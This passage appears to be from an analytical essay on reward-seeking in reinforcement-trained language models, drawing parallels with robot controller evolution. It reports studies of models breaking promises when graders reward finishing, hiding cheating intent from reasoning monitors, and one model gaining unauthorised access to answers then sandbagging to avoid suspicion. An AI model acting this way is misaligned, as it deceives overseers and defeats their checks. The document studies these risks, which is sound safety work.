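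Another experiment tested whether the effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
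|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% rate was close to the late version's rate before it trained on any documents. The documents that described an honest grader changed the rate more. The late version's honesty in this test therefore depended heavily on whether honesty appeared to earn a reward.

Other evidence supports this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had an average grader gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The paper also cites work by Anthropic in which researchers altered the internal activity that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was evidently helping the model score well.

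The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was a course project on a different model, so it limits how widely the o3 result applies without contradicting it. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their claims to the coding environments they tested.

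Real trials are less informative if a policy can recognise that it is being tested. A robot walks the same way whether or not a camera is recording it, but a reward-seeking model may behave well only when someone appears to be grading it. This weakens early stopping, spot checks and refitting, which all assume that a policy behaves similarly in trials and in use. Restrictions on which actions the policy can take still work, because they apply regardless of what the policy has inferred about its grader.

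### What varied training favours

Reward-seeking is also a particular problem for randomisation. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent trained in a game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Randomising the coin's position would fix this, because running right would then often fail. Randomisation can't separate reward-seeking from good intentions in the same way, because a reward-seeking policy scores just as well as a well-intentioned one when the grader rewards what the developers want, and higher when it rewards something else.

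The theory of how traits spread explains why variety might even make the problem worse. It starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. When offspring inherit a trait unchanged,

change in a trait's average = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. If each kind's share of the next round of answers were proportional to its current share times its average reward, answers with such reasoning would make up 11.8% of that round. The reasoning becomes more common because it accompanies higher reward, whether or not it causes that reward.

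*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the equation also describes reinforcement learning in small language models. The researchers added an artificial trait to answers and varied its correlation with the quality that determined their reward. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones less common, much as the equation predicted. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

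Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

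A simple count shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, divided equally among the environments.

| Environments | Updates that can reinforce a strategy specific to one environment | Updates that can reinforce a strategy that works in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

As the number of training environments grows, a policy gets less and less practice at a trick that passes one set of unit tests, but the habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment. Careful reasoning can too, so variety favours general strategies, both good and bad.

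*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical sketch, examines when reward-seeking would prevail. In each environment,

average reward = p · S + (1 − p) · L

where p is the probability that the model seeks reward in an attempt, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it uses skills specific to that environment. If S is higher than L, training raises p. But training also improves the specific skills, and if L catches up while p is still small, reward-seeking stays rare. Adding environments tips the balance, provided that reward-seeking carries over from one environment to the next more easily than the specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, roughly according to a power law.

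These conclusions depend on assumptions about transfer that may not hold in a large model. The o3 results are consistent with the conclusions but do not test them, because the researchers followed one run over time and did not compare narrower and broader training with equal compute. Longer training alone could have caused the rise.

Randomisation still works against exploits that depend on one version of an evaluator, but it could encourage a policy to identify each version and adapt to it. The policy can do this if the prompt reveals which judge will score the answer. If developers instead choose among several judges at random and give no sign of which one they chose, the policy can't tailor its answer to that judge and has to score well on average across all of them.

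This theory gives the comparison some support, because it uses the same account of selection that applies to evolving controllers. A controller with memory could also infer the friction of a simulated floor and adjust its gait, which is useful on a real floor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the properties that make reward-seeking a plausible outcome of such selection, a simple goal and little unnecessary reasoning, make several related motives plausible too. A low grader gap would not necessarily rule out those motives.

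### Correction can hide the fault

When roboticists correct a simulator, they can check the result with a camera or motion tracker that the controller doesn't influence. Developers of language models often rely on the model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. But the model produces both the reasoning and the behaviour, so training can change one without changing the other.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but hid its intention. They recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

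Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such a penalty. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The researchers also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

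Correcting a model's behaviour can be just as superficial. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misconduct may change only what a model expects graders to reward in those situations. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

This weakens any remedy that uses the same signal both to correct the policy and to check the correction. Refitting an evaluator after each discovered exploit, for example, may leave the exploits that are hardest to see. Koos and colleagues' transferability approach has a mild version of the problem. Evolution selects for low predicted disparity between simulation and robot, so it could favour gaits that the prediction model wrongly rates as transferable. New runs on the robot would expose these gaits, because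 the controller can't change how the motion tracker records them. Limits on the policy's actions also remain effective, since they don't depend on detecting exploits.

The closest equivalent for a language model is a check on its actions that is not used in training. Google must have had some such check to identify shortcuts that the model didn't mention, or it could not have reported the increase. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement.
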